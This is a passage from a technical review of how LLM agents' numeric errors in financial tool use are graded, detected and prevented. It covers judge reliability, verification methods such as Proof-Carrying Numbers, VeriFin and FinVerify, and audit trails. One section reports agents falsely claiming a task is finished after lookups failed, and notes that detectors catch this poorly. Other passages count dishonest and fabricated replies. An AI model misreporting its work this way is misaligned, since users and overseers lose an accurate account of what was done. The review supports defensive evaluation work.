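κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

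Suppose two graders each fail 10 of 100 answers about Norvane, and they have five of those failures in common. They both pass 85 answers, so they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had failed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders by counting the pairs of graders who agree. Suppose three graders all pass seven of ten answers, all fail one, and split on the other two, with two graders passing each answer and one failing it. On a split answer, one of the three pairs agrees, so average agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.867. The graders gave 25 passes and five fails, so chance agreement is (25/30)² + (5/30)², or 0.722, and kappa is 0.52.

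### Three automatic raters

In *ToolFailBench*, which tests whether models use the values a tool returns, Soni labelled answers by a vote among a set of rules and two LLM judges. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 overall. It ranged from 0.78 in real estate to 0.51 in finance, which is close to the value in the small example above. An uneven mix of labels could explain part of the low finance value, but Soni gives no raw agreement by domain, so this can't be checked.

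The raters agreed on the label for unnecessary tool calls in 95% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.23. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was high here (about 94%, calculated from these two figures) because most models almost never made an unnecessary call.

The two LLM judges agreed with each other (0.77) more than either agreed with the rules (0.65 and 0.66), and together they overruled the rules in 8.4% of cases. This fits Soni's explanation that the judges accept faithful paraphrases that the rules reject, but the comparison includes no human labels. The three raters would also agree closely if they all missed the same errors.

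The scores depend on the rater. On average, the judge based on Qwen3.5 gave clean tool-use rates about six percentage points lower than the judge based on GLM-4.7 did. If a judge is equally strict with every model, the ranking stays the same, but scoring by the rules alone changes it. Grok-4.3 leads Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning by 86.33% to 84.11% under the vote, whereas the two tie at 80.67% under the rules alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from fifth place to ninth.

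### Errors in both directions

After debugging the *NumTrace* scorer, Zhu and colleagues froze it and had a financial analyst check 360 claims against the filings. For each agent, the sample contained 60 claims that had passed every check and 60 that had failed at least one. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all scored claims.

On binding, the analyst judged 19.8% of the scorer's fails to be correct claims and 4.9% of its passes to be wrong ones. The second figure matters more because passes are far more common. Out of 1,000 claims, the scorer would pass 906 and fail 94, and about 44 of the passes and 75 of the fails would be wrong. The scorer therefore misses 44 of about 119 wrong claims, or 37%, and the true binding pass rate is 88.0% instead of 90.6%.

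The same calculation for each agent suggests that the scorer missed about an eighth of Claude Opus 5.5's wrong claims but nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers had debugged the scorer only on Claude's answers, which may have made it better at catching Claude's mistakes, but the samples are too small to be sure. In the reviewed sample, the scorer ranked GPT-6 Astra slightly above Claude (94.4% to 94.0%), while the analyst's labels put Claude ahead (94.4% to 89.7%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came last in both rankings.

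Most of the scorer's fails on the value check were false alarms. The analyst accepted 26 of the 31 sampled answers that the scorer had failed, and DeepSeek's pass rate rose from 95.6% to 99.6%, which nearly eliminates its apparent tendency to miscopy numbers more often than the other two agents.

The analyst saw labels from two LLMs before deciding, which may have influenced some decisions. The reference answers can also contain errors. Another analyst reviewed 853 of them in an early version and found that 96.1% were correct, and the researchers corrected the errors identified.

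### An auditor about as consistent as the experts

*AgenticFinBench*, which audits whole answers claim by claim, has the largest expert check of an automatic grader among these studies. Two of three senior financial experts labelled each sampled item without knowing which model had written the answer, and the third settled disagreements. The table compares the grader's labels with the settled labels, and the first two experts' labels with each other.

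| Decision | Items | Grader and experts agree | Kappa | Experts agree with each other | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trace support the claim? | 2,126 | 92.33% | 0.81 | 93.13% | 0.86 |
| Is an unsupported claim true? | 1,372 | 91.62% | 0.82 | 90.31% | 0.81 |
| Does the answer meet a criterion? | 1,827 | 87.14% | 0.73 | 86.37% | 0.73 |
| Does it contain a listed fault? | 1,128 | 84.84% | 0.70 | 85.37% | 0.71 |

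The grader agrees with the experts about as much as they agree with each other, so replacing it with a single expert would probably not make the verdicts much more reliable.

Even so, 92% agreement leaves about 8% of verdicts in dispute, which is more than the 0.03% to 2.38% of claims that *AgenticFinBench* reports as hallucinations. When hallucinations are this rare, even a low rate of wrong verdicts can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 claims are false and the auditor finds all of them, but also wrongly refutes 0.5% of the true claims. About 50 of the 70 claims it flags would be true. The audit reduces this risk by rechecking every refuted claim against the saved evidence and withdrawing the refutation if the evidence doesn't contradict the claim. But the overall agreement rate still can't show how many of the remaining hallucination labels are right.

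GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.03% is two claims out of 7,380, so changing one verdict would raise or lower it by half. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. When the 18 configurations were ranked by the share of answers containing a hallucination, only two of the 17 neighbouring pairs differed by more than that choice could explain.

In a separate test, experts compared pairs of answers that the rubric alone ranked one way and the audit, which deducts points for false claims, ranked the other. The experts agreed with the audit's ranking in 66.1% of pairs and with the rubric's in 19.9%, which is good evidence that the deductions improve the grading.

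### A judge checked on 30 items

There is much less evidence that the judge in the tool-failure study is reliable. Sethi and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels with one annotator's on 30 replies. The model and the annotator agreed on 94.4% of replies to questions within the tool's declared purpose, with a kappa of 0.89. If that means 17 of 18 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 99%.

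The judge recognised all ten fabrications in the sample, but the annotator confirmed none of the ten "unfaithful refusal" labels it gave to refusals of questions outside the tool's purpose. The main analysis excludes these questions, which limits the effect of these errors on the results.

The central comparisons would hold even if the judge were fairly inaccurate. For example, occasional mislabelling could not explain the improvement from the status line. The count of six remaining dishonest replies is less reliable, because a judge that mislabels even one reply in a hundred could have wrongly flagged or missed that many.

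### Judges that grade their own family

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family. Sethi and colleagues warn that LLM judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. They tried a judge from another family but dropped it because it never used the label for unfaithful refusals.

*FinTrace*, which grades runs on a financial data service, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge all 13 models, including itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with an overall score of 0.750, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.737. GPT-5.4 scored higher on the three software-calculated metrics combined, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished ahead only because of the marks it gave as judge. An advantage of 0.1 out of 5 on each of the six judged metrics would account for the whole gap. This doesn't prove favouritism, and the ranking hardly changed when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but the gap is too small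 to be sure that Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs in second place.

Cao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 between an LLM judge and four financial experts on 100 questions. This measures agreement on the choice of reference runs, so it doesn't show whether the marks from 1 to 5 that the scores are based on are reliable.

Two of the other studies tested directly whether judges favour models from their own family. Soni found that the Qwen judge scored Qwen models 5.99 points lower than the GLM judge did, and other models 6.16 points lower, so it showed no clear preference for its own family. In *AgenticFinBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the rubric judge for four configurations that run on the same model. The researchers had MiMo-V2.6, from an unrelated family, judge 100 of the questions again. The estimated advantage for the DeepSeek configurations was 0.11 points out of 100, with an interval that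 included zero. The two judges' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.89, which means they ordered about eight of the 153 possible pairs differently. The test did not cover the claim audit, which a related DeepSeek model carried out.

### A dataset for testing detectors

Most of these validations cover one grader on one benchmark. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, published in October, built a common test for programs that detect errors in answers based on tool returns. It has 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them reserved for testing, and five labels. For a question about Norvane, they work as follows:

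- *Correct*: the answer reports the returned price of 48.20 dollars.
- *Answer mismatch*: the answer gives 41.00 dollars.
- *Overgeneration*: the answer adds a trading volume that is not in the return.
- *Undergeneration*: the user asked for price and volume, and the answer leaves out a volume that the tool returned.
- *Missing tool*: the answer offers to buy the shares, although no available tool can trade.

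The examples start from ToolACE, an existing collection of dialogues with tool calls on many subjects. The researchers made most of the errors by changing one part of the tool's return or the answer, so they know where each error is. In one example, an originally correct answer lists 30 "buy" and 10 "hold" analyst ratings for Apple. The researchers changed the returned figures to 17 and 3 and left the answer alone, so the two no longer matched. They also collected natural errors from small open-weight models and had LLM judges label them.

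Three LLM judges then checked the test examples, and ten people reviewed 50 examples each. The human reviewers agreed with 97% of the labels for correct answers, 96% for mismatches and 90% for missing tools.

Constructed errors can contain accidental clues. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence that began "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them without reading the return. The researchers reworded the endings and corrected a pattern in answer length, but other clues may remain.

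The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100. "Location" measures how well the detector marked the words that were wrong, and "answer" measures how well it classified the answer as a whole. Both averages leave out undergeneration, and the location averages also leave out correct answers.

| Detector | Mismatch, location | Average, location | Mismatch, answer | Average, answer |
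|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 50.99 | 65.79 | 55.15 | 64.95 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 56.07 | 67.84 | 55.81 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on document-search errors | 22.09 | 44.28 | 70.50 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 71.79 | 78.95 | 92.75 | 95.40 |

Mismatches matter most for market data, and the general-purpose models did badly on them. If a detector with an F1 score of 56 missed mismatches as often as it falsely reported them, it would miss 44% of mismatches, and 44% of those it reported would be wrong. Some of these errors may come from confusion among the five labels. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed average location scores by at most two points. The paper's text describes a sharp drop, but its table doesn't show one.

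The small trained model did much better, but it learned from examples made the same way as the test, so its score of 95.40 probably overstates how well it would check real financial answers. The model trained on document-search errors classified mismatches fairly well but rarely located the wrong value, so a developer could use it to flag answers for review but not to correct them.

Ivanov and colleagues also note that each example has only one label. A long financial report can misstate a price, omit a failed lookup and add an unsupported forecast all at once.

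### False claims of success

A harder case is an agent that reports a task as finished when it isn't, such as by claiming to have updated all 20 share prices after two lookups failed. Laksh Advani studied such claims in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). According to Sethi and colleagues, none of the judge configurations exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores separate false claims from true ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

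An AUROC of 0.65 means that when a true claim is paired with a false one, the true claim gets the more suspicious score about 35% of the time. A developer who sets the threshold to catch most false claims would therefore also flag many true ones.

The higher agreement in *AgenticFinBench* and the tool-failure study is consistent with this result, because those graders had a different task. They compared a specific statement with the trace, the tool's output or outside sources, whereas deciding whether an agent finished a whole task can require noticing that something never happened.

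### Which differences between models survive

A grader that makes the same kinds of error on every model makes differences look smaller. If it fails a share *a* of good answers and passes a share *b* of bad ones, then:

observed difference = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true difference

For binding in *NumTrace*, *a* is about 2% and *b* about 37%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6. Error rates that are the same for both models can't reverse their ranking as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, but rates that differ between models can, as the comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shows. The table applies this to the main comparisons.

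| Comparison | Reported figures | After allowing for grader error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on questions that need no tool | 8.91% and 98.00% correct | Holds, since it depends mostly on whether the trace contains a call |
| Failed lookups with and without an error status | 0 of 172 and 97 of 516 replies dishonest | Holds |
| One manager's position and group totals in *NumTrace* | 87.8–100% and 41.9–48.5% pass on binding | Holds, and the analyst's review suggests that group totals are even worse |
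| GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 0.9% and 41.7% of answers with a hallucination | Holds, though the exact rates are uncertain |
| Ignored returns in finance and cybersecurity | 12.24% and 0.68% | Size unknown, because strict rules produced both figures and raters agreed least in finance |
| Grok-4.3 and Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning | 86.33% and 84.11% clean tool use | Does not hold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *NumTrace* | 93.8% and 94.7% pass on binding | Order reverses under the analyst's labels |
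| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *FinTrace* | 0.750 and 0.737 overall | Too close to call |
| Top three configurations in *AgenticFinBench* | 89.20, 88.79 and 88.62 points | Too close to call |

The reported confidence intervals are not enough to choose between models with similar scores. They mostly reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, and they are calculated as if every verdict were correct. A developer comparing two such models would need an expert to check passes as well as fails from both. Checking only the fails would have missed the 44 wrong claims in every 1,000 that *NumTrace*'s scorer passed.

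## Methods that prevent or catch a wrong value before release

A benchmark grader checks an answer after the run has ended, often against a reference answer. An application that answers a user's question has no reference answer, so its developer needs other ways to stop wrong figures. The developer can restrict how numbers get into the answer, or check the finished answer and withhold whatever fails. Some of these methods provide guarantees by design, but a guarantee may cover only a small share of the possible errors. Others target more kinds of error, and only tests can show how often they succeed.

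### Letting a program insert the number

In ordinary tool use, a model reads 48.20 and types it again. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, proposed that the model write the name of the field instead. With Norvane's data, their method, SymGen, works as follows:

1. The program gives the model the returned data as JSON, with a price field and separate fields for annual and quarterly earnings.
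2. The model writes "Norvane trades at `{{ quote.price }}` dollars".
3. A parser replaces the reference with the stored value, so the user reads "Norvane trades at 48.20 dollars".
4. The interface keeps the link, and a user who hovers over the number sees which field it came from.

A reference can also contain arithmetic. If the model writes `{{ quote.price / earnings.annual }}`, the parser divides 48.20 by 2.41 and prints 20.0.

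The design guarantees that an inserted number equals the stored one, so the model can't mistype it or replace it with the memorized 41.00 dollars. If the earnings tool returned nothing, the parser prints a default such as "undefined". However, SymGen doesn't force the model to use references, so the model can still type 41.00 as ordinary text. To extend the guarantee to the whole answer, a developer would have to reject typed figures, with exceptions for dates and names such as "S&P 500".

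Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the data references in 20 summaries of basketball games, where many fields hold the same number. GPT-3.5's references pointed to the right field in 99.77% of cases, and GPT-4's in 99.52%. A program that searched the data for each number after the model wrote it found the right field in only 35.40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 46.10% for GPT-4.

The evidence on finance is limited. On 32 questions about companies, GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 93.75% when it typed the numbers itself and 87.50% when it wrote references to them instead, a difference of two questions. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 93.75% to 65.63% when it used references. Current models probably handle the reference syntax better.

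In another test, closer to the problem of remembered prices, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from records that sometimes contradicted the known facts. An automated question-answering check then compared each text with the record. Accuracy was 71.83% with references and 69.05% without them. When the prompt included two examples, it was 78.61% with references and 79.34% without them. Omitted facts also lowered these scores, so they don't isolate the use of remembered facts, but they show no large benefit from references.

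### A mark for numbers that match their source

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model type the number and has a program check it before display. The data service attaches an identifier to every value it returns, and the model must wrap the number in a tag with that identifier, such as `<claim id="q1">48.20</claim>`. The program looks up `q1` and gives the number one of three labels:

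- *Verified*: the number matches the stored value under a stated rule.
- *Flagged*: the number has a tag but doesn't match, as when the model writes 41.00 inside the tag for `q1`.
- *Bare*: the number has no tag. It appears without a mark, even if it is right.

The rule can require an exact match or allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a margin of error when the text contains "about". In an example with World Bank data, the service returned Philippine economic growth of 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The exact-match rule produced a warning, but a rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted the number.

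Solatorio proves that a number gets the verified mark only if it matches a retrieved value under the rule. The program assigns the mark, so the model can't produce it by typing a tick. The proofs are short because they follow almost directly from how the program works.

The guarantee depends on the rule used to compare the numbers. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, 48.20 and a mistyped 48.40 both become 48, and the 48.40 gets the mark. A developer can prevent this by rounding only the stored value and requiring the displayed number to equal the result.

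The method doesn't yet cover calculated values. Norvane's price and earnings could each carry a mark, but the ratio of 20.0 calculated from them could not. The method also depends on the model adding the tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest models do so with "reasonable recall", but gives no rate. If a model left out many tags, users would see many correct numbers without a mark and might learn to ignore missing marks.

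### Exact digits from the wrong field

Neither method checks whether the sentence describes the number correctly. Suppose the model writes that Norvane trades at `{{ quote.price / earnings.quarterly }}` times annual earnings. The parser divides the price, 48.20, by the quarterly earnings, 0.60, and prints 80.3. With Proof-Carrying Numbers, the model can tag 0.60 correctly but call it annual earnings, and the program will still mark the number as verified. That mark gives the user more reason to trust a wrong statement than if there had been no check.

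A developer could narrow this gap by having the program insert the period and unit with the number. The answer would then give Norvane's annual earnings as "0.60 dollars per share (quarter)", and a careful reader could see the contradiction.

It is unclear how many readers would notice a wrong field reference. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries, in some of which the researchers had swapped one field reference for another with a similar value. People who could see the links to the source fields decided 20% faster on average but were no more likely to recognise the error.

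*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for website-visit data that shows readers how a figure was calculated, not just the field it came from. When a user hovers over a claim that 31.30% of shoppers abandoned their carts, a panel shows which visitors the system selected and the subtraction it performed (67.3% − 36%). In one of two online experiments, each with 90 participants, people rated correct claims as more accurate with such panels than with no explanation. In the other, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with panels than with program code or no explanation. These ratings measure trust, not the share of errors that people found. Still, a panel that showed "48.20 / 0.60 (quarterly earnings)" would give Norvane's investors a better chance of noticing the error than a link to a single field.

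### Calculation in code

Instead of writing field names into its answer, a model can write a short program that fetches the data and does the arithmetic:

```
price = get_quote("NRVN")["price"]
earnings = get_earnings("NRVN", period="annual")["eps"]
print(price / earnings)
```

The values pass from the API to the division without going through the model's text, so the model can't miscopy them or divide them wrongly. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to whole agents. According to the paper, most agent frameworks copy values as text at every step. Its own approach lets the model work on the program's live data instead. In Nightjar, the system from *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), the model receives a reference of only a few digits, however large the data is, and inspects the parts it needs. This would suit long API responses.

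Doing the arithmetic in code removes only a small share of the errors in financial answers, because models rarely get the arithmetic wrong. In the program above, the model could still write `period="quarterly"` and get 80.3. It could also type `price = 41.00` in the first line. If the data service had not yet restated Norvane's earnings after the share split, the program would divide by the wrong figure. An empty return would stop this program with an error, but a model can write one that continues with a default value.

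The model also has to report the result. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a chemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. The simulator wrote its result to a report and, if the model asked, to a second file with more digits. When the harness saved the report as a file instead of pasting it into the conversation, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and usually answered from the second file. In one run, the report gave an acidity of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The model cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and answered 2.750.

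To isolate this effect, the same GPT-5.2 simulations were continued both with the report in the conversation and with it in a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with it in a file. When models were instructed to answer from the official report and saw the right value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. An instruction to round correctly did not help.

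The answer options often differed only in the last digit, so truncation was far more harmful than it would be for a price-earnings ratio. A more serious risk for finance is that the models sometimes answered from their own file when it contained a different quantity. If a developer saves Norvane's data in several files, the instructions should say which one to answer from. Inserting the program's result by reference would avoid the retyping.

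### Checking each claim against documents

The remaining methods let the model write freely and check the answer afterwards. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built *FinGround* for questions about company filings. It first retrieves relevant text and tables, then splits the answer into claims and sorts them into six types, such as plain numbers, comparisons and calculated values.

FinGround checks each claim according to its type. For a plain number, it compares the value, unit, period and company with a table cell. For a calculated value, it chooses one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs from tables and repeats the calculation. It accepts differences of up to 0.5%, so it would accept anything from 19.9 to 20.1 for Norvane's ratio. Finally, it rewrites claims that lack support and adds a citation to the table cell or paragraph.

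Guo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Its F1 score was 91.4%, with a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%. On 200 answers that three experts labelled independently, the F1 score was 90.8%.

FinGround's detector was weaker on small errors. In a test of 50 claims, it caught 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one. The previous day's share price is usually within that range, so FinGround could miss many of the stale quotes that are most important to catch in a market-data application.

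FinGround made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o but did not answer more questions correctly. When both worked from the same retrieved documents on FinQA's questions about company reports, 3.6% of FinGround's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's. The accuracy of the final answers was 75.1% for FinGround and 75.8% for GPT-4o. FinGround's rewriting also introduced new errors into 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims examined. Its mode that removes doubtful claims without rewriting them seems safer for prices and earnings.

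FinGround's detector, a small model with 8 billion parameters trained on GPT-4o's labels, costs about $0.003 per question, compared with $0.047 when GPT-4o does the checking. The whole process takes at most 3.8 seconds for 95% of questions. In a four-week trial at one financial firm, 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions and reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed. That count excludes any errors the analysts also missed.

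### Rebuilding the calculation from filed figures

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) treats the model's answer as untrusted and works out what it should have been. A language model proposes which figures and formula the question needs. A program then takes each figure from the XBRL tags in the company's filings and requires the concept, period and unit to match. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a list of documented definitions, never from the answer under test.

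For Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars, the conditions are:

*x*₁ = 34,550 (research and development)

*x*₂ = 27,601 (selling, general and administrative)

*v̂* = *x*₁ + *x*₂

|*v̂* − *v*| ≤ 0.5

Here *v* is the model's answer and *v̂* is the expected value, 62,151. A program called Z3 then tests whether the mathematical conditions can all hold at once. If a model gave the previous year's total of 57,467, the conditions would conflict and VeriFin would reject the answer. If VeriFin can't find a figure or an authorised formula, it abstains, neither accepting nor rejecting the answer.

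For a sum like this, ordinary recalculation would give the same result. Z3 also lists the conditions that conflict, and a developer can return that list to the model. On one test set, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of rejected answers after receiving this kind of feedback, compared with 6.5% after a general request to try again. The two figures come from different subsets of answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

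Hall and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, none of the accepted answers whose correctness they could determine was wrong. This result is strong but not a guarantee, because Z3's verdict is reliable only if the earlier steps, which involve a language model, supply the right figures and formula.

The tests also suited VeriFin. The researchers built XBRLFiling, their set of 600 questions, from the same calculation relationships in filings that VeriFin uses to check answers. Their list of definitions includes 19 written for FinanceBench, another of the three sets. VeriFin also had little chance to fail on some combinations of model and question set, such as GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, where the model gave only three wrong answers.

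VeriFin's caution leads it to reject some correct answers. On XBRLFiling, it rejected 37 of GPT-5.5's 597 correct answers. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected 73 correct answers and accepted 35. In one case, it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with data for fiscal 2026, which is the kind of period error it was meant to catch.

### Five checks and a gate

FinVerify, published in November 2026, adds further checks to this approach. Guan and colleagues derived them from the 190 wrong agent answers that they had sorted by cause. The checks cover whether:

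- the cited documents were public by the date in the question
- the source contains the figures
- the figures are comparable in period, unit and company
- the calculation is right and agrees with the company's own accounting relationships
- the formula fits the financial measure in the question

In FinVerify, a language model extracts the figures and supports each with an exact quotation. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence. Fixed rules then decide which checks apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes all of these checks, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. Discarding unmatched quotations stops the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still attach the wrong period to a real quotation.

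In one test, an answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets for fiscal 2025 as 8,946 million dollars. The answer passed the source and arithmetic checks because four figures in the filing add up to that amount. But the company's definition of current assets also includes inventory of 4,804 million dollars, which brings the total to 13,750 million. FinVerify took the formula from the filing, so it rejected the answer.

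FinVerify and VeriFin checked the same 600 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave on XBRLFiling. Guan and colleagues also tested FinVerify on 357 long answers by financial agents and ran an LLM judge on both sets.

| Answers | Checker | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | VeriFin | 455 | 0 | 46 | 92 | 7 |
| XBRLFiling | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 94 | 4 |
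| XBRLFiling | LLM judge | 254 | 4 | 247 | 92 | 3 |
| Agent answers | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 135 | 67 |
| Agent answers | LLM judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 69 | 1 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify released more correct answers than VeriFin but also released one wrong answer. The agent answers were much harder to check. An application that released only the answers FinVerify accepted would have shown users 90 of the 357 answers, 21 of them wrong, and withheld 98 of the 167 correct answers. Using the LLM judge instead, it would have shown 275 answers, 120 of them wrong.

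Even this result may overstate performance on new agents, because the researchers derived the checks from the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test. FinVerify could also read filing tables that the judge could not, so better evidence may explain part of its advantage. It needs one language-model call to check a simple answer and several for a long one, and reviewing the answers it withholds takes further work.

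Both systems depend on an authoritative source. On FinQA, where FinVerify had only a passage and a table, it rejected 25 wrong answers and accepted 49 others. On TAT-QA, a similar dataset, it rejected 4 wrong answers and accepted 43 others.

Live share prices don't appear in company filings, so neither system could use XBRL data to confirm Norvane's price of 48.20 dollars. Both could check its earnings per share, but a check against Norvane's original annual report would accept the outdated API record, because both give the pre-split figure of 4.82 dollars. To catch the error, the checker would need a later filing with the restated figure or a record of the split.

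### A certifier for every number

In *NumTrace*, Zhu and colleagues propose a runtime certifier that would release a number only if its record showed the right binding. The certifier would have to establish this from XBRL data and filing rules, without a reference answer. If the model reported Norvane's quarterly figure of 0.60 dollars as annual earnings, the certifier would detect that the figure covers three months and withhold it.

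Nobody has tested this certifier. Zhu and colleagues describe it in a few sentences as a next step, and their experiments don't include any checker that works without reference answers.

A certifier would be hard to build. The scorer in *NumTrace* had the company, period and scope that each question required. A certifier would have to infer them from the user's words, and "Norvane's earnings" could mean the latest quarter, the last fiscal year or the past 12 months. It would also need written rules for each type of document, as the scorer did. Even with reference answers, the scorer passed some wrong bindings.

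Certifying each number separately would not be enough either. The proposal builds on a framework that requires a certificate for each step of an agent's run before the agent carries it out. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) cites that framework as showing that a run can break the rules as a whole even if each step is permissible. Norvane's ratio of 10.0 is a similar case. The price of $48.20 is correct for today and the earnings of $4.82 per share are correct for the original report, but the price is for a post-split share and the earnings are for a pre-split share. A certifier would have to check that both figures use the same share basis.

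### Which of Norvane's errors each method stops

The table below applies the methods to the wrong ratios for Norvane. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, since no study has tested them side by side on market-data returns. "Remembered price" covers both the missing call and the ignored return, because the answer contains 41.00 dollars in either case. The three columns about earnings are for an answer that states the earnings as well as the ratio. The table omits forced tool calls and the status line because each addresses only one type of failure.

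When the API returns no data, a method that withholds an invented figure of $2.90 will also withhold a figure of $2.41 from the model's training that happens to be correct. This tradeoff is reasonable for figures that change.

| Method | Remembered price | Quarterly earnings taken for annual | Earnings invented after an empty return | Outdated earnings copied from the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by reference, with typed figures blocked | Prevents | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
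| Proof-Carrying Numbers | Shows without a verified mark | Misses | Shows without a verified mark | Misses |
| Calculation in code | Prevents if the code reads the price from the return | Misses | Prevents if the code stops when a value is missing | Misses |
| FinGround | Can catch if the evidence includes the quote, but weak on small differences | Can catch | Can catch | Misses unless it retrieves a newer filing |
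| VeriFin and FinVerify | Should abstain, for lack of a supporting figure | Can catch | Can catch | Miss if they consult the original report |
| Runtime certifier (untested) | Would withhold | Would withhold | Would withhold | Would withhold only if its sources show the split |

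## Audit trails, record-keeping rules and evidence from firms

FinVerify, VeriFin and similar checks run before an answer reaches the user. Months later, a client may dispute a figure or a regulator may ask where it came from. By then the share price has moved, so the firm can only show what it stored at the time. If it stored only the answer, it can't trace the figure to a source, even if the figure was correct.

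An audit trail consists of stored records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an answer came about.

### A record for one share price

Suppose a client asks about Norvane at 3.15 p.m. New York time on Friday 4 December 2026. The record below would let an outsider trace both numbers in the answer. The product names and version numbers are invented.

| Entry | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is Norvane trading at, and how many times annual earnings is that?" |
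| Model | `example-model-2026-11-02`, with its settings |
| Harness | Version 2.8.1, with its standing instructions and tool descriptions |
| First call | `get_quote(symbol="NRVN")` |
| First return, unedited | `{"symbol": "NRVN", "price": 48.20, "currency": "USD", "exchange": "NYSE", "as_of": "2026-12-04T20:14:58Z"}` |
| Time of receipt | `2026-12-04T20:15:03Z` |
| Second call | `get_earnings(symbol="NRVN", period="annual")` |
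| Second return, unedited | `{"symbol": "NRVN", "eps": 2.41, "currency": "USD", "year_end": "2025-12-31", "splits_through": "2026-12-04"}` |
| Time of receipt | `2026-12-04T20:15:04Z` |
| What the model read | Both returns in full |
| Calculation | 48.20 / 2.41 = 20.0, run by the harness |
| Final text | "Norvane trades at 48.20 dollars, which is 20.0 times its annual earnings." |
| Links | 48.20 to `price` in the first return, 20.0 to the calculation |

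The quote needs two timestamps, and neither the data service nor the harness has both. The service supplies the time the price applied, and the harness adds the time the quote arrived. Here they are five seconds apart. If the service had sent an old price, the gap would be hours or days. If the harness reuses a stored quote, the record should also show when it first fetched that quote.

The record has to keep the API's response unedited, because a harness that stores only "48.20" loses the currency, the exchange and the company. It should also name a fixed model version, since providers sometimes switch a general name such as "latest" to a new model. Failed calls and retries should be included too. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether the model invented a figure after a timeout or without trying the tool at all.

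An outsider can follow the link from the 48.20 in the final text to the `price` field and check that the company, currency and time match the sentence. If the text gave 41.00 instead, the record would show that the model had received 48.20 and misreported it. If the earnings response contained 4.82, the record would show that this outdated figure came from the data service. The record can't show whether 48.20 was the true market price.

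### Why asking again does not recover the answer

A firm that kept only the final answer might try to reconstruct the rest by asking the same question again. The price will have changed, and even a request for the original date may return a different figure. If Norvane splits each share in two in January, many data services will halve its earlier prices so that charts remain continuous. A request for the price on 4 December would then return 24.10 dollars, half the original price. Companies also restate their earnings, and statistical agencies revise figures such as economic growth.

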